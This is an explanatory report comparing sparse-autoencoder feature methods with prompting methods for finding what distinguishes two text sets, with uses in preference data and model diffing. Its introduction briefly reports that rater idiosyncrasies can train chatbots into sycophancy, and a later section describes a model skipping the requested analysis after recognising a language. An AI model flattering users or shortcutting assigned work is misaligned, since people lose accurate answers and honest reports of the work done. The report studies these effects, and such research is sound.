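# Learned text features versus direct prompting for finding what distinguishes two sets of texts

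## The task and the two ways of doing it

Social scientists and language model researchers often need to describe in plain words how two collections of texts, or text sets, differ. A political scientist may have speeches by Republicans and speeches by Democrats. A company that trains a chatbot may have answers that human raters preferred and answers they rejected. The analyst wants a short list of properties that are more common in one text set than in the other. Each property must be checkable, which means that a person could read a single text and decide whether it has the property. For example, "asks the reader a direct question" is checkable, but "is better written" is not, because two readers would disagree about it. This report calls each candidate property a hypothesis.

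*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem formally. The input is two distributions of text, D₀ and D₁, and the output is a phrase s. The phrase defines a function h_s(x₁, x₀), which equals 1 if people consider x₁ to be "more s" than x₀ and 0 otherwise. The best phrase is the one with the highest average h_s over random draws of x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀, so a phrase is good to the extent that it helps someone tell which text came from which set. This is ordinary machine learning, except that the search space is every phrase in English, which is awkward to search. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) defines the problem in a form closer to regression. The input is N documents, each with a target value such as group membership,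 and the output is a fixed number of statements about how the target varies with the text.

Both versions can find what predicts the label, which is weaker than finding what causes it. Xu and colleagues cite an example from congressional speech. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others, though parks are not inherently partisan. Even a perfect search would return that hypothesis, so someone has to know the data well enough to discount it or to compare only speeches that are alike in the relevant respect.

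### Why search without a list of suspects

An analyst could skip the search, write down a few suspected properties (length, politeness, flattery) and measure those. This takes little work and is often sensible, but it misses any difference that isn't on the list.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much seven attributes of AI answers, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, features the survey never asked about (length, formatting, refusal language) tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the seven attributes did. This may be partly because the text measures were crude, since participants who prioritised an attribute did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. Still,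 an auditor who started from the seven attributes would have missed formatting altogether.

Finding what distinguishes two sets of texts has practical importance for preference data, because developers train chatbots on it. The data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one the rater preferred. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that raters have idiosyncrasies nobody would think to list, and that training can turn these into sycophancy or overconfidence. LLM judges, which are language models that score answers in place of people, can also have unexpected preferences. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) observe in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* that most studies of judges test a fixed set of known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and so are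 unlikely to catch a preference that appears only in, say, legal advice.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations detect only what they were designed to detect. A revised chatbot may have changed in ways that no test covers. Model diffing is the search for such changes, often by comparing two sets of texts, the old model's answers and the new model's.

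### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

One way of searching starts by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which several of these studies use, produces 1,536 numbers per text. A regression on those numbers can often predict the label quite well, but it explains very little, because each concept is spread over many dimensions and each dimension contributes to many concepts, as O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Learning that dimension 817 predicts preference, for example, doesn't tell the analyst which concept is responsible.

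A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each embedding in a more readable form. It exploits the fact that any one text does only a few of the things that texts can do. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used the k-sparse version for their method HypotheSAEs:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

Here e is the embedding, and b_pre is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts first. The matrix W_enc has M rows, so multiplying by it yields M scores, one for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result z has M entries, of which at most k are active. The decoder is linear. Each feature has one fixed direction in embedding space (a column of W_dec), and the reconstruction ê is a weighted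 sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss ‖e − ê‖², the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. In practice, the loss also includes an auxiliary term that revives features which have stopped activating on any input.

Training does not use the labels, so the dictionary describes the texts in general rather than what separates the two sets. The network learns to rebuild each embedding from a few features in this shared dictionary, and the loss has no term for whether those features are meaningful. The features that work best tend to be ones that recur as a unit across many texts, so they often match a concept a person would recognise, though some fit no description.

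The settings M and k control how fine-grained the dictionary is. M caps the number of concepts for the whole corpus, and k caps the number for any one text. In an example from Movva, Peng and colleagues, an SAE trained on restaurant reviews with M = 16 and k = 4 might learn a single feature for mentions of price. Doubling M might split it into high prices and low prices, and doubling k as well might add niche features such as the number of exclamation marks. If M and k are too large, the dictionary fills up with redundant or uninterpretable features. They used values from (M, k) = (32, 4) for a small set of Wikipedia articles to (4096, 32) for congressional speeches. Sparse codes can keep most of the information in an embedding. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active per sentence, explained more than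 92% of the variance in 1,024-dimensional embeddings.

Other studies instead apply SAEs to a language model's internal activations, which exist separately for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its activations through a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features. They then represented each document as a vector containing each feature's highest activation on any token. The reader need not be the model that wrote the texts.

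An SAE on whole-text embeddings can be small because the analyst trains it on the corpus at hand, and its features describe whole documents. A token-level SAE comes with a huge general dictionary that the analyst can reuse on other corpora, but its features respond to individual positions in the text. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens means that a single token is enough to activate it for the whole text.

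That favours surface detail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, some on single tokens and some on the average activation over spans of 32 to 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for. By this measure, 17.2% of the features were high-level in a standard token-level SAE and 34.8% in the SAE that reconstructed span averages. Averaged activations are not quite the same as the output of an embedding model, so this bears on the choice only indirectly. But Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, also report higher interpretability scores for SAEs on text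 embeddings than for SAEs on language-model activations. Surface detail can still be useful. If one chatbot has started putting everything in tables, for example, the analyst needs a feature for table syntax.

### The two routes, step by step

With a dictionary available, the features route runs as follows.

1. **Embed.** Compute an embedding for every text in both sets. For preference pairs, one option is to subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and work with the difference.
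2. **Learn the dictionary.** Train an SAE on the embeddings. Its output is a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature.
3. **Select.** Fit a regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients (the lasso). The penalty drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and the analyst tunes it until the desired number of features remains, say 20.
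4. **Label.** Show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it is weak or silent, and ask what sets the strong ones apart. The reply is the feature label, and it serves as the hypothesis.
5. **Test.** Have a language model judge, on texts that played no part so far, whether each one has the property as worded. Each such judgement is an annotation. Then check that the property is still commoner in the expected set.

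Labelling is the delicate step, because a feature can predict preference very well and still get the wrong label, and then step 5 tests a different property from the one the regression selected. Researchers therefore measure a label's fidelity, which is how well it predicts where its feature is active. O'Neill and colleagues had one model label features of scientific abstracts and a second model guess, from the label alone, which unseen abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between the guesses and the actual activations was between 0.65 and 0.71 in computer science and between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the SAE. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual check for token-level features, which is finer because the model has to predict which tokens in a text activate the feature. Movva, Peng and colleagues generated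 three candidate labels per feature and kept the one with the highest fidelity.

The prompting route needs no dictionary.

1. **Sample.** Draw some texts from each set, few enough to fit in a prompt.
2. **Propose.** Ask a language model, the proposer, what differs between the two groups. Repeat with fresh samples.
3. **Validate.** Have a second model, the validator, check each hypothesis on texts that the proposer has not seen, and drop the ones that fail.
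4. **Remove duplicates.** Merge the hypotheses that restate one another.

The details vary between papers. Zhong and colleagues could show their proposer only five texts from each set because the GPT-3 of the time had room for little more, and they checked each of 60 candidates on 400 pairs. Kempf and colleagues had a language model note the differences between two answers to the same prompt, one pair at a time. They then clustered the notes and summarised each cluster, so they merged similar differences before validating them.

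Both routes use language models, but at different stages. In the features route, a regression over all the texts selects the differences, and a language model then describes them. In the prompting route, a language model proposes differences after reading a sample, and the counting comes afterwards. The features route therefore cannot find a difference that its dictionary has no entry for, and the prompting route is limited to what the model proposes. Both also depend on the annotator, the model that does the final checking. If it cannot recognise sarcasm, neither route can establish that one set is more sarcastic.

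### Measuring whether a hypothesis holds

The simplest measure of a property is its separation score, which is the proportion of preferred texts among those that have the property, minus the proportion among those that lack it. A score of zero means that the property carries no information about preference. Movva, Peng and colleagues define the score as an absolute value, but they report it with its sign, which shows whether the property is more common in preferred or dispreferred texts.

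AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5. For a single yes-or-no property, it equals ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positive and negative texts that have the property. AUC is therefore very sensitive to how common a property is, while separation is much less so. For example, HypotheSAEs produced the hypothesis that news headlines mentioning photographs or images get more clicks. It had a separation of 0.26 but an AUC of only 0.51, because the property is informative where it occurs but seldom occurs. AUC is more useful for a whole list of hypotheses in one regression, or for a whole set of features, which is how Wedgwood and colleagues use it.

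Any search through hundreds of candidate hypotheses will turn up some that fit by luck, so the test has to use held-out texts that weren't used to find the hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues searched on answers to 1,000 prompts and tested on answers to another 500. It is easy to miss text that appears in both sets. Movva, Peng and colleagues noticed that the same headline could appear in several experiments in their data, so they made sure no headline was on both sides of the split.

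Testing more hypotheses also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. The p-value of a hypothesis is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the property were equally common in both sets. If 20 false hypotheses are each tested at the usual threshold of 0.05, on average one will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%. This strict threshold can reject real but weak differences. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. An analyst who only wants leads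 to follow up may well prefer to control the false discovery rate.

### One property, both routes

Suppose there are 10,000 preferred answers and 10,000 dispreferred ones, and that 600 of the preferred and 300 of the dispreferred contain a worked example. Of the 900 answers with a worked example, 600 (67%) are preferred. Of the 19,100 answers without one, 9,400 (49%) are preferred, so the separation is about 0.17. The AUC is ½ + ½(0.06 − 0.03) = 0.515, barely above guessing.

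A difference of this size across all 20,000 texts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence from a held-out portion is weaker. With 1,000 texts a side, the expected counts are 60 and 30, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. This treats the texts as independent, although answers to the same prompt are not quite independent. That p-value passes a Bonferroni correction for 20 hypotheses but not for 100. With 400 texts a side, the p-value is about 0.04, which fails the correction even for two hypotheses.

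For the features route to get that far, the dictionary needs a feature that is active on roughly these 900 texts, or 4.5% of the corpus. Since at most k of the M features are active on any text, the average feature is active on at most k/M of the texts. At (32, 4) that is one text in eight, or 2,500 texts, so the feature for worked examples would probably also be active on many other texts. If those other 1,600 texts split evenly between the sets, the feature's separation falls from 0.17 to about 0.07. At (256, 8) the average is 625 texts, which is close to the size needed. At (4096, 32) it is 156, and there may be separate features for worked examples in algebra, in cooking and in code, each active on only some of the 900 texts. Real features vary widely around these averages. If a suitable feature exists, the lasso still has to select it from among all the features, and the labelling model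 has to identify what the strongly active texts share. If most of those texts are algebra, the label may be "solves a maths problem", and the test will then check for maths problems instead of worked examples.

Direct prompting can miss the difference because the proposer sees only a sample of the texts. With five random texts a side, the chance that at least one preferred text contains a worked example is 27%. The chance that two or more do while none of the dispreferred texts does, which is about the least that would look like a pattern, is under 3%. Across thirty such prompts, the chance of this happening at least once is a little better than even. With 50 texts a side, the expected counts are 3 and 1.5, and the preferred sample will contain more worked examples about two times in three. With 500 a side, which current models can take in if the answers are short, the counts are around 30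 and 15, and the preferred sample will nearly always contain more. But the proposer then has to pick out about 45 texts among 1,000, alongside any more obvious differences between the sets.

One advantage of direct prompting is that the proposer only has to suggest a pattern once, without detecting it across the texts. A single answer with a worked example might prompt the suggestion, as might general knowledge of what people like in an answer. The validator then counts how often the pattern occurs in each set.

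## Showing a language model samples and testing what it proposes

Direct prompting can be useful even if the proposer is wrong most of the time, because the validator checks every hypothesis. The check is needed because the proposer, a language model, reads only a few dozen texts out of thousands and then generalises about all of them. This approach already worked fairly well in 2022, with models far weaker than today's, and later prompting methods such as HypoGeniC and Inverse Constitutional AI also separate proposing from checking.

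### GPT-3 as the proposer

Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that listed five texts from each set and ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This contains two hypotheses, and the second describes a group, so a validator that reads individual texts cannot check it. The researchers therefore stopped GPT-3 from using the word "group" and cut off each completion at the first comma or full stop.

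Choosing the five texts from each set took more work, because the two sets usually overlap. Suppose 60% of one set is about sport and 30% of the other. Five random texts from the first set will typically include two about something else, and five from the second will include one or two about sport. The proposer may then find no pattern, or the wrong one. To avoid this, the researchers trained a text classifier, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which set a text came from. They made ten prompts from the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, ten from the top 20% and ten from all of them, and took two completions from each prompt, which gave 60 hypotheses. GPT-3 still read only ten texts at a time, but in most prompts a classifier trained on the whole collection had narrowed the choice. The most confidently classified texts are extreme cases, so they are poor evidence of how common a property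 is, and the researchers left the validator to estimate that.

The validator was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. It received one text from each set, labelled sentence A and sentence B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answered the same question with the two texts swapped, and the two answers gave a score for the pair:

score = ½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

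V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", s is the hypothesis, and the first text listed is sentence A. The score is 1 if the model outputs "yes" only when sentence A is the text from D₁, and 0 if it outputs "yes" only when sentence A is the text from D₀. If it outputs the same answer both times, the score is ½, so a bias toward "yes" does not raise a hypothesis's score. The system ranked the 60 hypotheses by average score and returned the top five.

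Neither model had been trained for its role, and no suitable training data existed, so Zhong and colleagues made some. With GPT-3's help, they wrote 302 hypotheses, ranging from "loves school" to "is written in first person". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each one, and crowdworkers removed the texts that didn't fit. As examples of texts without a property, the researchers mostly reused texts written for other hypotheses. This doesn't work for a property as common as the past tense, so in such cases GPT-3 wrote texts with a contrasting property, such as the future tense. The researchers trained the proposer to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that didn't, and the validator to identify which of two texts fit a given hypothesis.

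They tested the system on 54 existing classification datasets for which people had already described how the two classes differed. For each dataset, they took the best of the five outputs and rated how close it came to the human description, without knowing which version of the system had produced it.

| Version of the system | Datasets with an output close to the human description |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no training for the role, no validator | 7% |
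| The same proposer, with the validator | 31% |
| The same proposer after training, with the validator | 61% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters after training, with the validator | 76% |

The rise from 7% to 31% is the best evidence for the design. Both rows use the same proposer, so the good hypotheses were already among its suggestions and the validator moved them to the top. Memorisation doesn't explain the gain from training, because a version that could only choose among the 302 training hypotheses reached 19%.

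The best system's output was unrelated to the human description on six datasets, but on two of those the system was right. These two were the classes of a well-known dataset that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing. The system described the "objective" class as film plot summaries and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that this was what its creators had collected. On another of the six, a class of questions asking about an entity, the system failed. The closest of its five outputs was that the text contains a word that rhymes with "tree".

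These datasets are easier than preference data because most of them sort texts by one main property that fits in a short phrase, while preferred and dispreferred answers differ in many small ways at once. The outputs were still useful beyond the benchmark. On a spam dataset, the system reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a spam classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed.

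### Telling the proposer what the analyst wants to know

Two sets of texts can differ in hundreds of ways, and an analyst usually cares about only a few. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the analyst's goal to the proposer's prompt. For example, the goal might be to compare the side effects of two drugs using patients' reports.

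An advantage of prompting is that a proposer told the goal can ignore irrelevant differences, such as language when the goal is to compare topics. A regression selects whatever predicts the label, whether or not it is of interest. The researchers illustrate this with naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts. Given English texts on one topic and German texts on another, it picked out words like "the" and "die", which revealed nothing about the topics. A lasso over SAE features would probably select a feature for German first, and the analyst would have to remove it by hand.

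The proposer, a later version of GPT-3, could handle 4,096 tokens, and the researchers limited the prompt to 3,200 to leave room for the reply. They started with 25 texts from each set, cut each text to at most 256 tokens, and dropped texts until the prompt fitted. With long texts, that leaves about six from each set. They also balanced the samples so that no word was much more frequent in one set, because otherwise GPT-3 tended to report differences in vocabulary, such as frequent use of the word "hey". They repeated this with different samples until they had 60 hypotheses. The validator, a Flan-T5 model trained on crowdworkers' judgements, then checked each hypothesis on individual texts. The system kept the hypotheses for which the difference between the sets had a p-value below 0.001.

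To measure accuracy, they generated 300 pairs of text sets with two planted differences each. One was relevant to the stated goal, such as topic, and the other was a more obvious distraction, such as language. The system gave one answer, and another language model judged whether it was equivalent to the relevant difference. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the results were:

| | With the goal | Without the goal |
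|---|---|---|
| With the validator | 27% | 15% |
| Without the validator | 8% | 5% |

These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. When answers similar to the planted difference also counted as correct, the full system reached 53%, and GPT-4 without the goal or validator reached 24%. Part of the goal's benefit comes from the test's design, since a system without the goal could correctly report that one set was in French and still be marked wrong. The design less easily explains the validator's benefit. But each artificial set contained only ten texts, so the test does not measure how well the system searches a large corpus.

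The researchers also collected 675 realistic problems, with an average of about 17,000 texts per set. On 100 of these, three of the researchers rated hypotheses from GPT-3 without knowing which prompts had included the goal. They judged 79% of the hypotheses fully relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average rating was 1.20 without the goal and 1.68 with it, while crowdworkers' average rose only from 1.44 to 1.56.

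### Finding what has changed in a model

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used prompting for model diffing, comparing a language model with a modified version of itself. They used a much stronger proposer and more careful statistics. Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the prompts could not cause a difference in topic between the two sets of answers. They note that earlier methods for comparing chatbots, such as VibeCheck, do not control for this.

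They first grouped the prompts by meaning, either with existing categories or by clustering their embeddings. For each cluster, they showed GPT-5 the two models' answers to 20 prompts and asked for one description of how the models differed, in at most 100 words. Clustering helps because a difference that appears only in answers about religion, for example, would be rare in a random sample of all answers but may be common within its cluster.

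A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then tested each hypothesis on prompts from the same cluster that GPT-5 had not seen. It was given the hypothesis, one prompt and one answer, but was not told which model had written the answer. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the answer fitted the hypothesis's description of the original model. If the hypothesis is informative, the original model's answers should score higher. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the scores together and calculates how likely one model's answers would be to rank so high by chance. Its test statistic, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the AUC. Pope and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the hypotheses from one collection of prompts, controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05.

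Finally, to remove redundant hypotheses, they scored a shared set of answers under every accepted hypothesis, grouped the hypotheses whose scores rose and fell together, and kept one from each group. This merges hypotheses that sort the answers in the same way, even if their wording differs. GPT-5 also summarized recurring themes, but the researchers did not test this summary.

The number of judgements per hypothesis, between 80 and 400, limits how small a difference the test can detect. They estimate that if only one of 135 hypotheses were true, it would need an AUC of about 0.72 to pass with 80 judgements and 0.60 with 400. More true hypotheses would relax the threshold somewhat. The difference in the previous section's worked example, 6% of answers against 3%, would produce about 12 cases against 6 in 400 judgements and fail the test even without a correction. So this method finds differences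 that affect a sizeable share of the answers in a cluster.

#### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known difference by telling one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights, and giving the other copy no such instruction. They ran the whole procedure four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts asked whether the model would say various statements. The researchers excluded the statements written for the planted persona, leaving 35 clusters, so the method had to detect a Hindu persona, for instance, from answers about immigration or art.

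Nearly every cluster produced a hypothesis that passed the test. The average AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same cluster and 0.88 on prompts from other clusters. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each hypothesis named the planted persona. At least one hypothesis named it in every run, and on average 65% of the clusters produced a hypothesis that did. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, this judge agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with the other 77% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

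Recovery in every run is a lenient measure because one match in 35 is enough. The 65% figure is more informative, and it means that about a third of the hypotheses passed the test without naming what the researchers had planted. Most of these described a related but vaguer trait. Their average AUC within their cluster was still 0.90, perhaps because the unmodified model's responses often included a disclaimer that as an AI it had no opinions, which makes almost any persona easy to spot.

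The average also hides large differences between personas. 88% of clusters revealed the planted persona when it wanted to influence the world, but only 10% did when it opposed LGBTQ rights. Pope and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's reluctance to play that role. If they are right, the answers contained little to find. Other personas, including one that opposed abortion and had a recovery rate of 42%, appeared only in response to the right questions.

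#### Three real changes

They then examined three modified models. The first was a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a process called reasoning distillation. The second was a Llama model with ten facts edited directly in its weights. The third had undergone "unlearning" to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: Persona, with statements about values and personality; BOLD, with the openings of Wikipedia sentences; and TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

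| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step. It also identified itself as an AI more often and rejected harm more consistently.

Fact editing is the strongest case for open-ended search, because it had side effects, such as mentions of Albania, that nobody would have listed in advance. Scores on a standard test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "yes" or "no" to the Persona statements, changed by only about 0.015 on average. But the edited model's free answers changed a great deal. It turned personal questions into questionnaires with rating scales, and it drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the topic.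 One of the ten edits had changed the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the Albanian capital, and another involved Tajikistan.

The unlearned model provided a check on false hypotheses. GPT-5 wrote a hypothesis for each of the 135 Persona categories because the prompt asked for one. None passed in any of the three runs, and their average AUC was 0.50. Without the test, an analyst would have had 135 plausible descriptions of differences that a second model could not detect in new answers. On BOLD, about ten hypotheses passed. The unlearned model left blanks, gave vaguer completions and made more factual errors, but the effect was weak (average AUC 0.59).

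This is good evidence that the test rejects false hypotheses, but the comparison is not a true null, because unlearning had changed the model and may have had effects too small to detect. Comparing two batches of answers from the same model would be a cleaner check. The results also depend on the choice of validator. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-5 nano, the three changes still ranked in the same order by size, but the number of accepted hypotheses about unlearning fell from ten to one or two, most likely because the replacements were worse at telling the models apart and missed real differences.

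Showing the proposer more answers barely changed the number of accepted hypotheses. With 10, 20 or 30 answers from each model, and Gemini as the validator, the method accepted 114, 117 and 111 hypotheses about distillation. Differences that are common within a cluster are already visible in ten answers. This experiment could not show whether the same holds for rare differences, because they would have failed the test anyway.

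### Where false hypotheses come from

Some false hypotheses come from chance patterns in the samples. If a quarter of the texts in each set have some property, the sets don't differ on it. But in a sample of five texts from each set, there is about a 5% chance that three or more texts on one side have the property and none on the other do. A reader could notice hundreds of properties, so a dozen or more might look like clean differences. A language model asked to find a difference will usually report one. Zhong and colleagues noticed in 2022 that even their trained proposer sometimes "rants" about a single text. Larger samples make large accidental gaps rarer, but they also contain more small gaps that the proposer could report.

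Other hypotheses are badly worded because they describe a whole text set. When Zhong and colleagues compared popular Urban Dictionary definitions with the rest, GPT-3 proposed that the popular ones were "more likely to include slang". A validator can't meaningfully judge that of a single definition, so the 2023 system detected comparatives and had GPT-3 rewrite them, here as "includes slang". A subtler problem arose when comparing reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, where the hypothesis was that reviews mention American Airlines' staff being unfriendly. Reviews of Delta will rarely mention American Airlines' staff at all, so this hypothesis would pass the test even if Delta's staff were just as rude.

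The third source is the proposer's prior knowledge. A model that recognises the subject can write sensible hypotheses without using the texts. Yu, Yu and colleagues tested this directly in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026). They gave Claude Opus tools for searching 69 books and other texts from Project Gutenberg, about five million words, and told it to investigate English intensifiers such as "very", "really" and "utterly". It began with four hypotheses, including that when one intensifier declines, another takes its place. After noticing that "really" was about 20 times as frequent in drama as in poetry, it added a fifth hypothesis that the choice of intensifier depends on how formal the writing is.

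The researchers then gave the same model nearly the same instruction without the corpus. It produced six well-formed hypotheses, and the researchers judged its initial hypotheses as competent as those produced with the corpus. It also predicted that "really" would be more frequent in informal writing, which is close to the one hypothesis that the data had prompted. The corpus made it possible to measure the difference, with "really" occurring 352 times per million words in drama and 17 times in poetry, while the model without the corpus could only predict the direction. The corpus also led Claude to distinguish three ways in which intensifiers change meaning, which it did not do without the corpus.

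Linguists have written about intensifiers for more than a century, so a model is unusually likely to recall good hypotheses on this topic from its training data. The study also covered only one topic and one model, and the researchers judged the hypotheses themselves. A model would have much less to recall about a company's private preference data, but it could still propose what people generally like in an answer, such as more detail, a polite tone and clear formatting, without reading the samples. Those guesses will be right if the raters are typical, but the proposer may miss what the raters prefer if their tastes are unusual.

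*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar shortcut and a way to block it. Language models had to work out a language's grammatical features from a collection of sentences. One model recognised Estonian and answered from what it already knew about the language. When the researchers enciphered the text, the model did not name the language but reached the same answer, writing 18,847 characters of analysis instead of 2,620. It could therefore analyse the data, but had skipped most of that work when it recognised the language.

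An analyst who wants to ask about the tone of chatbot answers can't encipher them, but can hide which set is preferred. Hiding such information conflicts with giving the proposer a goal. For example, a goal that says two sets of speeches are by Obama and Trump makes the hypotheses more relevant, but also lets the model use prior information about the two men to answer.

### Which errors testing removes

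Testing hypotheses on held-out texts removes most chance patterns and most wrong guesses the model made from prior knowledge. A guess that holds in those texts is as valid as a pattern the model noticed in the samples.

Testing does not remove hypotheses that are true but trivial. For example, one finding that Zhong and colleagues confirmed with human raters in 2023 was that news headlines from 2020 discussed the coronavirus more than those from 2019. They proposed rating novelty by whether a person could think of the hypothesis within five minutes without seeing the texts. Giving GPT-3 the goal raised the average novelty rating from 0.97 to 1.24 out of 2. The corpus experiment suggests an easier filter, which is to run the proposer once without any texts and set aside whatever it lists.

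A hypothesis can also pass without being accurate in every clause, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge. The 2022 system cut GPT-3 off at the first comma, but theirs allowed GPT-5 100 words, and most of its hypotheses contained several claims. One accepted hypothesis about the unlearned model included a claim about where a Lil Wayne song had premiered, a detail from a single answer that was unlikely to recur in new ones. The hypothesis passed because something else in it helped the validator. The test also favors long hypotheses, because they separate the models better. One about how the distilled model responded to narcissistic statements had an AUC of 0.90, while a one-sentence summary of it had an AUC of 0.75. An analyst who wants a list of separate properties would have to split such hypotheses and test each part again.

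Errors by the validator are harder to catch, and their effect depends on what it has to judge. In the test that Pope and colleagues used, the validator guesses which model wrote an answer, and the researchers know the right answer. A poor validator will miss differences, but its mistakes cannot create a difference where the answers have none. When the validator judges whether a text has a property, its mistakes can create a false difference. For example, it might mark positive airline reviews as praising the breakfast even when they never mention it, and good breakfasts would then appear to distinguish happy customers. Testing on new texts doesn't expose the error, because the validator makes the same mistake on them.

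Zhong and colleagues' human checks in 2023 suggest that this matters. Their system accepted 3,296 hypotheses on the realistic problems. Checking them all with people would have cost too much, so they picked 21 that looked likely to hold, and 13 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%. The 21 were not a random sample, and some of the eight that failed may be true, since people checked fewer than 200 texts for each. For all 13 that passed, the validator's estimate of the difference between the sets was higher than people's. For example, one hypothesis was that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary more often mention a lack of legroom, and the difference was 0.38 by the validator's judgements and 0.16 by people's. Some of this discrepancy may come from the rating scale, since people could say they were unsure, which pulls averages towards the middle. The validator was poor at measuring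 the size of a difference but still useful for ranking hypotheses, since its order was similar to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

Testing cannot reveal a difference that the proposer never suggested. In a small preliminary trial with groups of Wikipedia sentences, Zhong and colleagues compared their own hypotheses with GPT-3's. They found something GPT-3 had missed in about a third of cases, although GPT-3 found something they had missed in nearly every case. About a third of GPT-3's valid hypotheses were also variations on one another, so a long list can cover fewer differences than its length suggests. Pope and colleagues tried to counter this repetition by periodically listing in GPT-5's prompt the themes it had already covered and requesting something else. The accepted hypotheses about distillation then overlapped slightly less in wording, but their number fell from 124 to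 117 with 20 answers per model.

Yu and colleagues expect a model's omissions to be systematic, since it may check first for patterns that are common in its training data and leave unfamiliar ones unexamined. They suggest planting patterns that cannot have been in the training data and testing whether the model finds them. The planted personas only partly meet that standard, because a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about Hindus and narcissists.

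## HypotheSAEs against prompting methods on headlines, speeches and reviews

Learning features doesn't depend on what a proposer suggests, so it may find differences that prompting misses. Movva and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing HypotheSAEs with three other methods. HypotheSAEs produced more than twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as HypoGeniC, a prompting method, for about an eighth of the cost. But the comparison favoured HypotheSAEs in some ways, and HypoGeniC ranked above it in a later study on other data.

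### From features to hypotheses

HypotheSAEs follows the steps of the features route set out earlier. If Z is the table of SAE features for all the texts and y is the label, the lasso chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

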